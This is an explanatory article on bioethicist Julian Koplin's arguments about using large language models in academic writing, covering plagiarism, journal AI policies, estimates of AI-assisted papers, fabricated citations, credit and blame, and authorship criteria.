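# Julian Koplin on large language models in academic research, writing and authorship

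## Koplin's writings on AI in scholarship and the questions they address

Julian Koplin is a bioethicist who lectures at Monash University in Melbourne, mostly on the ethics of human tissue, stem cells and new technologies. He received his doctorate there in 2017, according to Melbourne Law School's *Dr Julian Koplin*, and was a research fellow at the University of Melbourne from 2018 to 2022. Since December 2022 he has also written about whether scholars may use AI programs such as ChatGPT to help write their papers, and what they owe to readers and other scholars if they do.

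### Language models, plagiarism and academic credit

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on one. Koplin's slides for a talk at Melbourne Law School, *Generative AI & Academic Research*, explain the procedure with the unfinished sentence "I went out to walk my…". The program uses patterns in its training text to identify "dog", "bicycle" and "toddler" as possible next words. It picks one, adds it to the sentence and predicts again. If it picks "dog", the text might continue with the walker returning home without incident, or with rain starting to fall. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on human feedback, which made its answers more consistent and led it to decline some requests.

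Large language models predict likely words without checking whether the resulting sentences are true, and this misled early users. Koplin mentions Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who relied on ChatGPT and cited six court cases that did not exist. Koplin's own students had used it to summarise papers and got details that were completely wrong.

Plagiarism means using another person's words or distinctive ideas in one's own work without crediting them. It is wrong partly because it deceives the reader and partly because it harms the original author. In an article for The Conversation, Koplin describes plagiarists as taking credit for ideas that should have gone to someone else. Credit matters to academics' careers because hiring committees and grant panels judge them by what they have published. *Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (2026) reports that twenty institutions account for roughly 75 percent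 of the papers in each of sociology's top three journals, and concludes that the main purpose of publishing in such a journal is probably to advance professionally.

The same incentives shape how people use LLMs. In *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, Li Huiyu (2026) describes a mathematical model of how scientists divide their time. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, helped build it. Even if LLMs are cheap, fast and accurate, the model predicts that scientists will use the time they save to start new projects rather than improve existing ones. Bergstrom blames a system that rewards the number of papers, and would prefer tenure committees to read a candidate's five best.

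### The 2022 blog post

Koplin's first piece on the subject came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release and dealt with students. He wrote *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models*, a guest post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, with Joshua Hatherley, who was then also at Monash. The post opens with six paragraphs of sober warning. According to these paragraphs, a student who used ChatGPT for significant portions of an essay would be committing plagiarism. The student might not understand the work, which would probably be shallow, and would miss the chance to learn to think critically.

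The next heading is "Everything that you just read was generated by an AI". Under it, "we" confess to having given ChatGPT a prompt about plagiarism in education, from which it produced the article. "We" add that readers may be surprised, since the article seems well written, but that a text with no human author is likely to lack depth. The heading after that repeats the first with the word "still" added, because ChatGPT had written the confession too.

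The two human authors started writing only at this point. They judged both texts to be neither brilliant nor terrible, and said they could not have told them from the work of a competent undergraduate. This was a demonstration rather than an experiment, since there were only two short texts and the judges knew where they came from. It was still enough to make the practical point that if two university philosophers could not spot such an essay, a busy marker would not do better.

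ChatGPT wrote the post's flat statement that a student who leans on ChatGPT commits plagiarism, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Koplin's view. He and Hatherley did not disown it altogether, however, and later in the post they credit ChatGPT's essay with finding all the main problems that ChatGPT poses for student work. In his writing from 2023 onwards, Koplin came to reject extending the claim from students to researchers, because an essay exists to train and test the student, whereas a journal article exists to produce useful knowledge.

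In the rest of the post, the authors worry about mass-produced propaganda and fake reviews, citing two 2019 studies in which readers found machine-written news or propaganda about as credible as the human-written kind, or more so. They also worry about jobs, particularly that machines will take over work people enjoy, such as writing. On bias, they report a small experiment in which they asked ChatGPT for stories beginning "The woman was a…". In eight of the ten openings they print, the woman is "a force to be reckoned with"; in the other two she is "a force of nature". The male characters were more varied and included botanists and fishermen. The authors remark that there is nothing wrong with being a force to be reckoned with, but that it is restricting to be allowed to be only one thing.

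Their central complaint is that LLMs are necessarily bullshitters, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the term. Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who knows the truth and works against it, from the bullshitter, who does not care what is true. LLMs fall into the second group, they argue, because they have no grasp of the world that their sentences describe. One of their tests shows what this might mean for scholarship. They asked ChatGPT to find and discuss recent news stories, and some of its answers seemed plausible until a quick search showed that the articles did not exist.

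The post offers teachers several remedies, though its authors have little confidence in any of them. Examiners could set questions on obscure authors or last month's news, since ChatGPT knew little about either. They could also let students use the program openly and mark them on their arguments instead of their prose. Detection software would catch some cheating, but it would also flag students whose own writing resembles a machine's. The post describes supervised exams with pen and paper as a "final desperate measure". Some of the weaknesses it hoped to exploit, such as answers of only 300 to 500 words, were specific to ChatGPT as it was in December 2022. The doubts about detection software stayed relevant for longer, and Koplin used them again in his argument about journals.

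### From students to researchers

The works that followed dealt with academics' own writing. In May 2023, Koplin, Hatherley and twelve others published a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023). It argued that people who use an LLM can be fully to blame for bad output but earn less credit for good output.

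Koplin sets out his own view most fully in a sole-authored article, "Plagiarism, Academic Ethics, and the Utilization of Generative AI in Academic Writing", in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy* (volume 37, issue 2, 2023). He judges any use of an LLM by whether it helps academia produce useful knowledge. He made the same case to a law school audience in the Melbourne talk. The slides are undated but list the article as forthcoming, which suggests the talk dates from 2023. In May 2024 he argued in The Conversation, for a general readership, that journals should worry about poor quality control and not about AI as such. In a September 2025 preprint, he and his co-authors consider a harder case, in which an idea reaches a paper through an LLM and its link to the scholar who first had it is lost.

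This list omits the 2024 "Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models in academic writing" because Koplin did not co-write them. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu, who wrote the credit–blame comment with him, did. The guidelines are evidence of what these collaborators think, and Koplin may or may not agree with them.

His recent work on AI extends beyond scholarly writing. His Monash University publication list includes a 2025 review of the ethics of using AI to assess embryos and a comment from the same year, written with Porsdam Mann, Savulescu, Earp and others, on using AI to help people facing genetic decisions.

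### What journals ask of authors

By the time Koplin gave his talk, a few papers had appeared with ChatGPT as a co-author, and many publishers had responded by forbidding it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors still tells authors, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, not to list or cite an AI tool as an author, and it holds humans responsible for whatever the tool produces. At the time of the talk, publishers disagreed about how to treat AI-written text published under a human's name, and Koplin distinguished four policies on the matter.

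How many journals follow each of them became clear later. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and sorted them into similar groups, except that they put all disclosure rules together. (Disclosure here means a statement in the paper saying whether, and sometimes how, the authors used an AI tool.)

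| Policy | Koplin's examples, 2023 | Journals in January 2025 (He and Bu) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Many journals by default, until they write a rule | 1,529 with no stated policy, 2 openly permissive |
| Disclosure of use | JAMA Network, Nature journals | 3,556, including those that also ask how |
| Disclosure of use and its nature | PLOS ONE: which tools, used in what ways, and how the authors validated the results | Part of the 3,556 above |
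| Prohibition | The *Science* family of journals | 27 |

By October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy. Prohibition remained very rare.

The *Science* journals, Koplin's best-known example of prohibition, later dropped their ban on AI-generated text, on 16 November 2023. The original rule at *Science*, which its editors Vinson and Kmec reproduce in *AI in Publishing*, barred AI-generated text, figures and images unless the editors gave explicit permission. No other policy that Purdy compared in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* forbade AI-generated text. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), authors may now use AI to help write a manuscript if they declare it in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and give the tool, its version and the full prompt in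 the methods section. AI-generated images still need an editor's permission, and reviewers may not use AI at all.

So Koplin was out of date when he wrote in The Conversation, six months later, that *Science* disallows any AI-generated text. The error doesn't weaken his reasons for opposing bans, but those reasons matter less now that so few journals have one. His other complaint, that compulsory disclosure discourages good uses of AI, applies to about seventy percent of the journals in the January 2025 count, and to more of them since then.

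The distinction between his two kinds of disclosure has also become less clear. He put the Nature journals among those that require authors to disclose only whether they used AI. According to the University of Göttingen's *AI Disclosure Policies by Major Journals*, these journals require authors to name the specific tools and describe what each did, in the methods section or the acknowledgements. That is close to what he reported of PLOS ONE, while *Science* goes further in one respect by requiring the full prompt.

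### How many papers

In The Conversation, Koplin quoted an estimate that 1 percent of all journal articles published in 2023 may have contained AI-generated text. The estimate was based on counts of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "commendable", "meticulously" and "intricate". Most later studies also use word counts, and nearly all of them have produced much higher figures.

Such counts rely on word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 100 sentences that scientists write unaided, and in 5 of every 100 that an LLM has reworked. If it now appears in 2 of every 100 published sentences, then an LLM has probably reworked a quarter of those published sentences, because three parts unaided text mixed with one part reworked text gives that rate. Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied this method to whole vocabularies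 in 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. When they tested it on text mixed in known proportions, its error stayed under 3.5 percentage points. By September 2024, LLMs had substantially modified an estimated 22.5 percent of the sentences in computer science abstracts, compared with 7.7 percent in mathematics and 8.9 percent in the Nature group of journals. The modified sentences could be spread thinly over most papers or concentrated in a few.

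Kyle Siler, of the University of Toronto, searched the full texts of 7.3 million articles from four publishers (Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS) for 228 words whose frequency had jumped after 2022. He estimated that 57 percent of the articles published in 2025 showed signs of LLM influence, up from 12 percent in 2023. The 57 percent includes everything from articles with slight LLM influence to articles that an LLM wrote almost entirely. Koplin's figure for 2023 was 1 percent, which shows how much such estimates depend on the method. Siler also found higher rates at lower-ranked universities than at elite ones.

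Biomedicine appears to have gone furthest in using LLMs. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak 2026), a study with Lena Holzwarth as first author, estimates that 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of LLM-associated words by the end of 2025. The figure was 77 percent for 2025 as a whole and 52 percent for 2024, as Wang Fang (2026) reported in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. Part of the rise over earlier estimates comes from better measurement. The same team had previously found LLM use in at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts; its new method, which is meant to estimate the actual rate rather than a minimum, gives 31 percent for that year's abstracts.

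All these word counts share a weakness, because they depend on how often words like "intricate" would have appeared had nobody released an LLM, and nobody can observe that after November 2022. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes a passage on this problem from a recent study of astronomy papers, which found LLM assistance in more than half. According to that passage, the baseline has to come from a model, so every estimate depends on the model chosen.

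A stricter measure gives a much lower figure than 77 percent. Richard She, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, ran biomedical articles through Pangram, a program that classifies passages as human or machine-written. NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that 12.4 percent of the 2025 papers contained at least one passage that Pangram classed as AI-written. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a paper can carry traces of an LLM's vocabulary without containing a passage that a detector would class as AI-written. Koplin judges each case by what the author used the LLM for, but Andrew Gray, of University College London, told Wang that current tools cannot distinguish a text that an LLM generated outright from one whose grammar it tidied.

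Authors could supply the missing information themselves, but few do. He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing, although the rate was rising and had reached 0.43 percent by early 2025. Biologists may disclose AI use more often. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM. Journal policies seem to have had little effect on how people write. AI-assisted text grew at about the same pace in journals with a policy as in those without one, though He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to show an effect.

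## Whether using AI-written text is plagiarism, and which uses are acceptable

### The plagiarism analogy

Koplin thinks comparing AI-written text to plagiarism won't settle whether a researcher should publish it under her own name. His Melbourne talk, which outlines the argument of his 2023 article, begins with the common practice of judging something new by finding something old that resembles it. Plagiarism is the obvious match, but it supports two opposite answers. Like a plagiarist, the researcher doesn't deserve credit for text she copied and pasted. Unlike a plagiarist, she took the text from a program rather than a person. In The Conversation, Koplin compared ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete and doubted that it can have ideas at all.

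People's moral judgements seem to divide in a similar way. Brake, Lee and Friedman ran five experiments in which 1,705 people read stories about a poet who enters someone else's poem in a contest. The poem came from a friend, a little-known poetry blog or ChatGPT. In the first three experiments, participants thought copying from the blog was worst and saw little difference between copying from the friend and from ChatGPT. In the other two, they judged the poet more harshly if the friend or the blog had refused permission, but a refusal from ChatGPT made no difference. People apparently object both to the harm done to the source and to the copier's unearned benefit, and the second objection still applies when the source is a machine. But a poetry contest exists to reward talent, so the experiments are a poor guide to what people would think of a journal article.

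Some editors call using AI-written text plagiarism. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) quotes a rule of the philosophy journal *Ethics* under which authors plagiarise if they present an AI tool's sentences as their own words. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-assisted academic writing as a form of research misconduct* gives the reason that taking over an AI's draft does not make the knowledge in it the author's own. Koplin could accept this and still ask what harm the practice does.

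### Useful knowledge as the test

Koplin therefore starts again from the purpose of journals. In his view, publication rules should serve the goals of academia, so he asks whether each practice helps achieve the main goal, useful knowledge. He says the work of James Stacey Taylor, a philosopher who writes on publication ethics, inspired this approach.

Taylor (2023), in *Reassessing Academic Plagiarism*, argues that plagiarism is wrong to the extent that it impedes knowledge and understanding, and that the theft of credit is not the main wrong. He distinguishes two kinds. In replication plagiarism, a writer quotes or paraphrases an author without attribution. In bypass plagiarism, the writer cites the author but takes the quotation or paraphrase from someone else's account without citing that account. For example, a scholar might describe Kant's view of lying and cite Kant, but copy the description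 from a textbook. Taylor thinks this is worse than stealing Kant's ideas, and that replication plagiarism may not be an academic wrong at all. Most academics would think stealing the ideas is worse. But copying the textbook can impede understanding, because if the textbook got Kant wrong, the scholar repeats its mistake under Kant's name and readers can't trace it to the textbook.

Koplin is more critical of replication plagiarism than Taylor is. He grants that it can do some good, because a plagiarist may revive a forgotten idea. But it also separates the idea from its critics and from related work. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Koplin co-wrote, illustrates this with three imaginary papers. Smith publishes an idea in 1975, García finds a subtle error in it in 1978, and Müller refines it in 1981 to meet the criticism. If a writer now passes off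 Smith's idea as new, readers have no citation to lead them to García or Müller, so they will either have to find the error again or build on it.

Koplin's other complaint about replication plagiarism is that it gives influence and prestige to the wrong people. He notes that this does not apply to LLMs. ChatGPT has no career to harm, but the scholars whose work it learned from might still lose recognition. Koplin took up this problem two years later.

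### Which uses pass

Koplin approves of using an LLM to find and test ideas, do routine writing and produce drafts. For example, a bioethicist who has argued that parents may use AI to choose between embryos might ask an LLM for objections. If most are stale but one is good and new to her, answering it would improve her paper. She might also have the LLM cut her abstract to 200 words, or turn her notes into paragraphs that she checks against the notes. This would save her time for research, and the paper would lose nothing that a reader would want.

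Koplin's 2023 position also allows arguments produced partly or entirely by an LLM. In August 2026 a leading journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's LLM Claude. Simon Goldstein, of the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he says he worked with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". The article lists him as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that by the end of the month the journal had decided not to allow this again. By Koplin's test, the editors should have considered only whether the article taught its readers something, and the ban prevents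 them from applying that test to future AI-authored articles.

One of the three uses Koplin rejects is adopting an LLM's output wholesale without questioning it. On his slide he asks, "Surely nobody does this?", but in The Conversation he quotes a published paper on agricultural technology that includes an LLM's disclaimer that, as an AI language model, it has no direct access to current research articles. If nobody read that sentence before publication, the claims around it weren't checked either.

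He also objects to peppering a paper with citations that an LLM has suggested, which some people were recommending at the time. Suppose an author writes that many philosophers oppose a market in kidneys, then asks an LLM for three references to support the claim. All three may exist and even be about kidneys, but the author doesn't know whether they support the claim, and if they don't, the next scholar to rely on them will be misled. Koplin also objects to having an LLM summarise work that the author hasn't read carefully. He likens this to bypass plagiarism, with the LLM in place of the textbook on Kant.

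The same test gives a different result for student essays, because they exist to train and assess the student. The world doesn't need another sound essay on Kant, so little is gained if an LLM writes one.

### Bullshit and fabricated citations

All three rejected uses go wrong because the author trusts the LLM. Koplin thinks this is a mistake in principle because, as he and Hatherley argued in 2022, LLMs are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense. In the talk he adds that bullshitters care about how they come across, and that LLMs "want", in inverted commas, to appear to know what they are talking about. If so, when an LLM produces a true sentence, it does so by a kind of accident, and it is up to the author to check whether the sentence is true.

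Koplin based this view on the models of 2022 and 2023. In November 2026 an AI research system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed it, reported that Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it. This doesn't refute Koplin's claim that LLMs are indifferent to truth, but it shows that even if they are, AI systems can produce important truths. That matters more for his argument, because his test concerns knowledge rather than the attitudes of machines. He had also warned his audience that the models' limitations might soon disappear, and reminded them that in 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was at least fifty years off.

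Proofs are unusual, however, because a program can check every step. No such program can certify that an author has understood García's objection to Smith. References are an intermediate case, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists, and researchers have now done this on a large scale.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and looked for the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are somewhat too high, since 8 of the 75 "fabricated" references in a sample turned out to be real. Most of the models were small and cheap, and none had to search for sources before answering, so the results are little evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Naser also gave the models the same topics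 without asking for references, and their 3,030 answers contained no formal citations. This matters for Koplin whatever the model, because the fabrication came from asking for citations, as an author would who wanted to pepper a paper with them.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found even higher rates, between 14 and 95 percent, when they asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They also used software to check 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security published from 2020 to 2025. It flagged 2,530 citations whose details it could not match. Sixteen people checked these by hand over about a month and confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers. The share of papers with invalid citations was 1.61 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89 percent over the previous five years.

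That is a large rise. ChatGPT did not exist for most of those five years, so human carelessness must account for a good part of the earlier 0.89 percent, as Koplin would expect. Because the method compares titles, it misses real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

### Bans or better checks

Koplin's 2024 article in The Conversation argues against banning AI-written text, partly because detection is too unreliable for editors to enforce a ban. OpenAI withdrew its own detector, which had an accuracy rate of only 26 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent. If the 26 percent is the share of AI-written texts it caught, and 200 of a journal's 1,000 submissions contain such text, the detector would catch 52 of the 200 and wrongly flag 72 of the other 800. Human judges also make mistakes, and authors can avoid detection by rewording the output.

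His other reason is that a ban gives up the benefits of LLMs, which, used well, make writing quicker and so can help advance human knowledge. The *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, in Koplin's own field, has a strict rule. Its *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to a manuscript's content, style or citations, which would exclude the bioethicist with one good objection.

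Koplin instead proposes better quality control for every paper. Peer review often lets through serious errors by humans, and he sees no reason to treat an error differently because a machine made it. However, journals may not be able to provide the extra checking. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 77 percent of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

A dispute between two bioethics journals tested the proposal. In August 2025, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas against the Enhanced Games, a sports competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs. Arandjelović (2026) replied in the rival journal *Bioethics* in March with *Against moral panic and citation fiction*, arguing that several of Demas's references appeared not to exist and that some of the real ones did not support the claims attached to them. In an accompanying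 editorial, quoted by Gibson (2026) in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, Udo Schuklenk wrote that the automated reference check at Wiley, which publishes *Bioethics*, would have eliminated the manuscript before it went to reviewers.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the article in July. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), confirms that the article cited references that did not exist. Demas told the journal that he had written the text himself and had used generative AI to understand his sources, without adequately verifying the references. That is close to the use Koplin compared to bypass plagiarism. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) describes a similar case in May, when the journal retracted an article whose author gave much the same explanation.

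The affair mostly supports Koplin. A ban on AI-written text would not have stopped Demas, who says he wrote the text, and a detector might have found nothing. Looking up the references, the easier part of Koplin's remedy, would have exposed the fake ones, whether Demas or a machine had invented them. But it would not have caught the real sources that Arandjelović says Demas misused. Somebody has to read the sources to catch that, and the article had stood for seven months before Arandjelović did. This more laborious part of Koplin's remedy is still missing.

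In *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (Leiter Reports, 2026), Brian Leiter relies more on deterrence. He suggests that journals jointly blacklist for five years anyone caught submitting fraudulent AI-generated citations. This might frighten authors into checking their references. But if the penalty depends on the citations being AI-generated, editors would again have to prove where a text came from, even though references made up without AI do the same damage.

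### Savulescu and Schuklenk on plagiarism

Schuklenk had already written about plagiarism with Julian Savulescu, Koplin's occasional co-author, in the November 2025 editorial *Forget Plagiarism*. Savulescu and Schuklenk agree with Koplin that knowledge comes first. They write that, as far as knowledge is concerned, it makes no difference whether an LLM, a human or both produced a result, and that using an LLM ethically might even be a duty. Unlike Koplin in his talk, they also call plagiarism a "functionally obsolete" concept.

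Savulescu and Schuklenk argue that a thief can have an LLM reword stolen text until no software recognises it, and that nobody can then prove the theft. They cite an experiment in which Halaweh and Refae had ChatGPT paraphrase its own text repeatedly until every detector they tried, including Turnitin's, failed to identify it. This is good evidence that editors will miss competent cheats, but a weak reason to give up the concept of plagiarism, because an offence can be hard to prove and still be an offence. The editorial itself still calls the practice theft. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik disagree with it more directly in a 2026 commentary on the plagiarism of ideas. In Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026), Hosseini calls plagiarism an ethical and legal concern for researchers, students and the professions alike. The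 proposal to drop the concept is also older than Savulescu and Schuklenk believe. Eaton (2023) notes that Rebecca Moore Howard wanted to discard the term in 2000.

Instead of checking for plagiarism, Savulescu and Schuklenk would have journals assess how original the work is, what the human contributed, and how much useful knowledge it adds. Only the last of these is Koplin's test. They include the other two because universities also have to decide whom to hire and reward. Authors would describe their originality and contribution in detailed statements. Savulescu and Schuklenk admit that people can lie in these, but think that having to lie at length is some deterrent. This fits badly with their earlier claim that making authors acknowledge AI use achieves little when nobody can verify it. The mismatch may be because Schuklenk contributed the attack on plagiarism and Savulescu the new requirements,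 according to the editorial's contribution statement.

### Whether scholars should write their own sentences

Koplin's test applies to the finished article, and some critics think this leaves out what writing does for the writer. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, a post on the academic writing blog Inframethodology, argues that scholars publish mainly so that qualified peers can correct their thinking, since good results would circulate anyway in talks and emails. On this view, a scholar who composes her own paragraphs works out how her claims depend on one another, so she knows what to change when a critic refutes one. Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, disagrees in the same post. He says that in academic writing "What matters is the research, not the researcher," and regards AI as one more support for writers, like editors and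 dictionaries.

The blog's objection rests on Koplin's own goal of advancing knowledge, so he can't dismiss it as sentimental. If scholars correct their mistakes faster when they write their own sentences, drafting by LLM has a drawback that he left out. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence that they correct them faster, and Koplin could also reply that an author who has questioned every line of a draft, as he requires, is ready to defend it. But the objection does create a problem for his division between students and researchers. Many doctoral students submit published articles as thesis chapters, so the same text is both a contribution to knowledge and a test of whether its author can think. Koplin's rule permits an LLM to draft that text for a journal but not for a thesis.

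## Who earns credit or blame, and what authors should disclose

### Why blame comes more easily than credit

Under Koplin's test, a journal may publish any paper that adds useful knowledge, even if an LLM drafted it. The test does not determine how much credit the human author deserves or who is to blame if the paper is wrong. The 2023 comment that Koplin signed with thirteen others addresses both questions.

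Most earlier work on AI and responsibility was about blame. When an AI system harms someone, nobody may fairly deserve all the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Others think existing moral and legal standards are enough to trace the blame to whoever designed or controlled the system. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that LLMs create a similar puzzle about credit, since some of what they produce is good.

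Porsdam Mann and colleagues start from how people judge responsibility in general. Someone can be to blame for a bad outcome she never intended if she was reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good outcome, she must have made some effort, shown some talent or sacrificed something. An LLM removes much of the effort from writing but not the duty to check what one publishes, so its users may deserve less credit for good results but can still be blamed for bad ones. In the published version, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that using generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit". That is slightly misleading, because the bar stays where it was and the user does less to clear it.

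Suppose a paediatrician asks an LLM for a short review of how much of a sedative to give children. She skims the draft and submits it, and a journal publishes it. If the review is sound, hospitals will find it useful, and she deserves a little credit for seeing that one was needed, but hardly any for the reading, the weighing of evidence or the prose. Now suppose the LLM misplaced a decimal point, a hospital adopts the dose and a child stops breathing. The paediatrician did the same work in both cases and meant no harm, yet she is seriously to blame, because she could have looked up the figure in five minutes.

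If she had checked every figure against the original trials, she would deserve more credit for the sound review, and less blame for an error that no reasonable check could have caught. So the asymmetry doesn't mean LLM users are to blame for everything that goes wrong. It also doesn't rule out credit for quick work, since talent can be enough to earn it. An expert who picks out the one good objection among twenty poor ones has shown talent, even if it took her only a minute.

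The comment predicts that the asymmetry will matter at work as well. If LLMs take over skilled writing, many people will supervise programs that do the work they were once praised for. They will still take the blame for mistakes, but fewer of the successes will count as their own. The comment calls this an achievement gap.

The comment recommends that journals set explicit rules on whether an LLM can be an author and require authors to disclose LLM use. Authors would state whether, how and why they had used an LLM, and include their prompts and the resulting text in an appendix. Reviewers would then know which papers need extra checking, and readers could judge how much credit the humans deserve. Authors who had only asked an LLM for a title, or for help shortening a few sentences, would not have to disclose it. The fourteen authors followed their own advice by disclosing that they had used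 ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document and documenting this in an appendix.

### How the public judges

Three of the comment's authors, though not Koplin, later tested whether ordinary people judge in this way. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one story in which Robin produces a blog post, skims it and puts it online. Robin used a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, used a personalised LLM trained further on Robin's own earlier writing, or wrote the post by hand from information on the internet. In half the stories the post helped many people, and in the other half it was full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

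The table shows how much each kind of LLM changed the average rating, compared with writing by hand. Asterisks mark the statistically significant changes. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the answers about writing by hand.

| Country | Credit, standard LLM | Credit, personalised LLM | Blame, standard LLM | Blame, personalised LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
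| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Robin got less credit when using the standard LLM in all three countries, but not significantly less blame in any of them, which is what the comment would lead one to expect. British participants even blamed Robin more for using any LLM, and the researchers can't explain why. In every condition, Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one. This is weaker evidence because it was true even when Robin wrote without an LLM, and the researchers caution that they measured credit and blame on different scales.

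The personalised LLM is harder to fit into the comment's argument. Robin put no more work into the post than with the standard LLM, but got 14 to 18 points more credit for it in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore. In China the difference was about 5 points and not significant. Some participants explained that the post drew on Robin's own past work. If they are right, work done years earlier can earn credit for a new text, and a scholar who trains an LLM on her own papers can claim some credit for what it writes.

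None of this proves the philosophical claim, because a survey measures what people think others deserve, and people can be wrong about that. The experiment also covers only careless use. Robin skims the post in every story, so the results don't show how much credit people would give a scholar who spent a month checking and reworking an LLM's draft.

### Authors who write nothing

In academia, credit depends mainly on whose names are on the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

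1. She contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. She drafted the work or revised it critically.
3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

The 2023 comment grants that an LLM can arguably meet the first two authorship criteria. A user could also get it to type out its approval, but unlike a researcher's approval, this wouldn't commit it to anything. It can't be accountable either, because it can't answer for an error such as a wrong dose or suffer any consequences. In his talk, Koplin credits Ide, Hawke and Nakayama with showing that ChatGPT cannot meet all the criteria, and notes that the ICMJE agrees.

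*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Koplin did not co-write, argues that a person can be the author of a paper drafted by an LLM. It compares two imaginary professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough outline and a few citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, and Charlie revises it. Smith then checks the argument and citations and adds her name as senior author, without having written a word. Jones does the same with an LLM instead of a postdoc, and discloses this. Smith meets all four ICMJE conditions for authorship, and Jones contributed just as much, so Jones must be an author too.

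Anyone who rejects this conclusion can say that Smith isn't an author either. Hurshman and colleagues accept that this is consistent, but it would deny authorship to many researchers. They mention a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination with more than 15,000 co-authors. A rule that every author must write something would exclude the thousands who helped to collect and interpret its data.

The other response is to find a relevant difference between Smith and Jones. Only Smith trains a young researcher, which is a reason to hire postdocs but doesn't affect who wrote the paper. Jones also has more to check, because an LLM may invent a source and a competent postdoc probably won't. Hurshman and colleagues say that if Jones does check everything, her contribution may be more authorial than Smith's. If she doesn't, she hasn't reviewed the draft critically and fails the second condition.

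The analogy works less well for the amount of credit. Smith shares hers with Charlie, who will normally be first author, while Jones is the sole author and appears to have done both jobs. Hurshman and colleagues think this might be unfair to Smith, and see it as a practical reason to list the LLM as an author. But an LLM can't meet the accountability condition. It would be simpler to conclude that Jones is an author who deserves about as much credit as Smith, and less than sole authorship usually brings. Simon Goldstein's article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* raises the same difficulty, because he is its only author although Claude wrote most of it.

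### The 2024 guidelines and Koplin's doubts

Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu turned their views into rules in November 2024, with four new co-authors and without Koplin. Porsdam Mann, Vazirani and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models*, set three criteria that an author must meet together:

- **Human vetting.** At least one author guarantees the accuracy of the work, including each substantive claim and the evidence for it.
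- **Substantial human contribution.** Every author contributes substantially to the design of the work or to its data or sources. According to Whittaker, in *AI use in academia*, designing the prompts or fine-tuning the model also counts.
- **Acknowledgement.** Authors say that they used an LLM.

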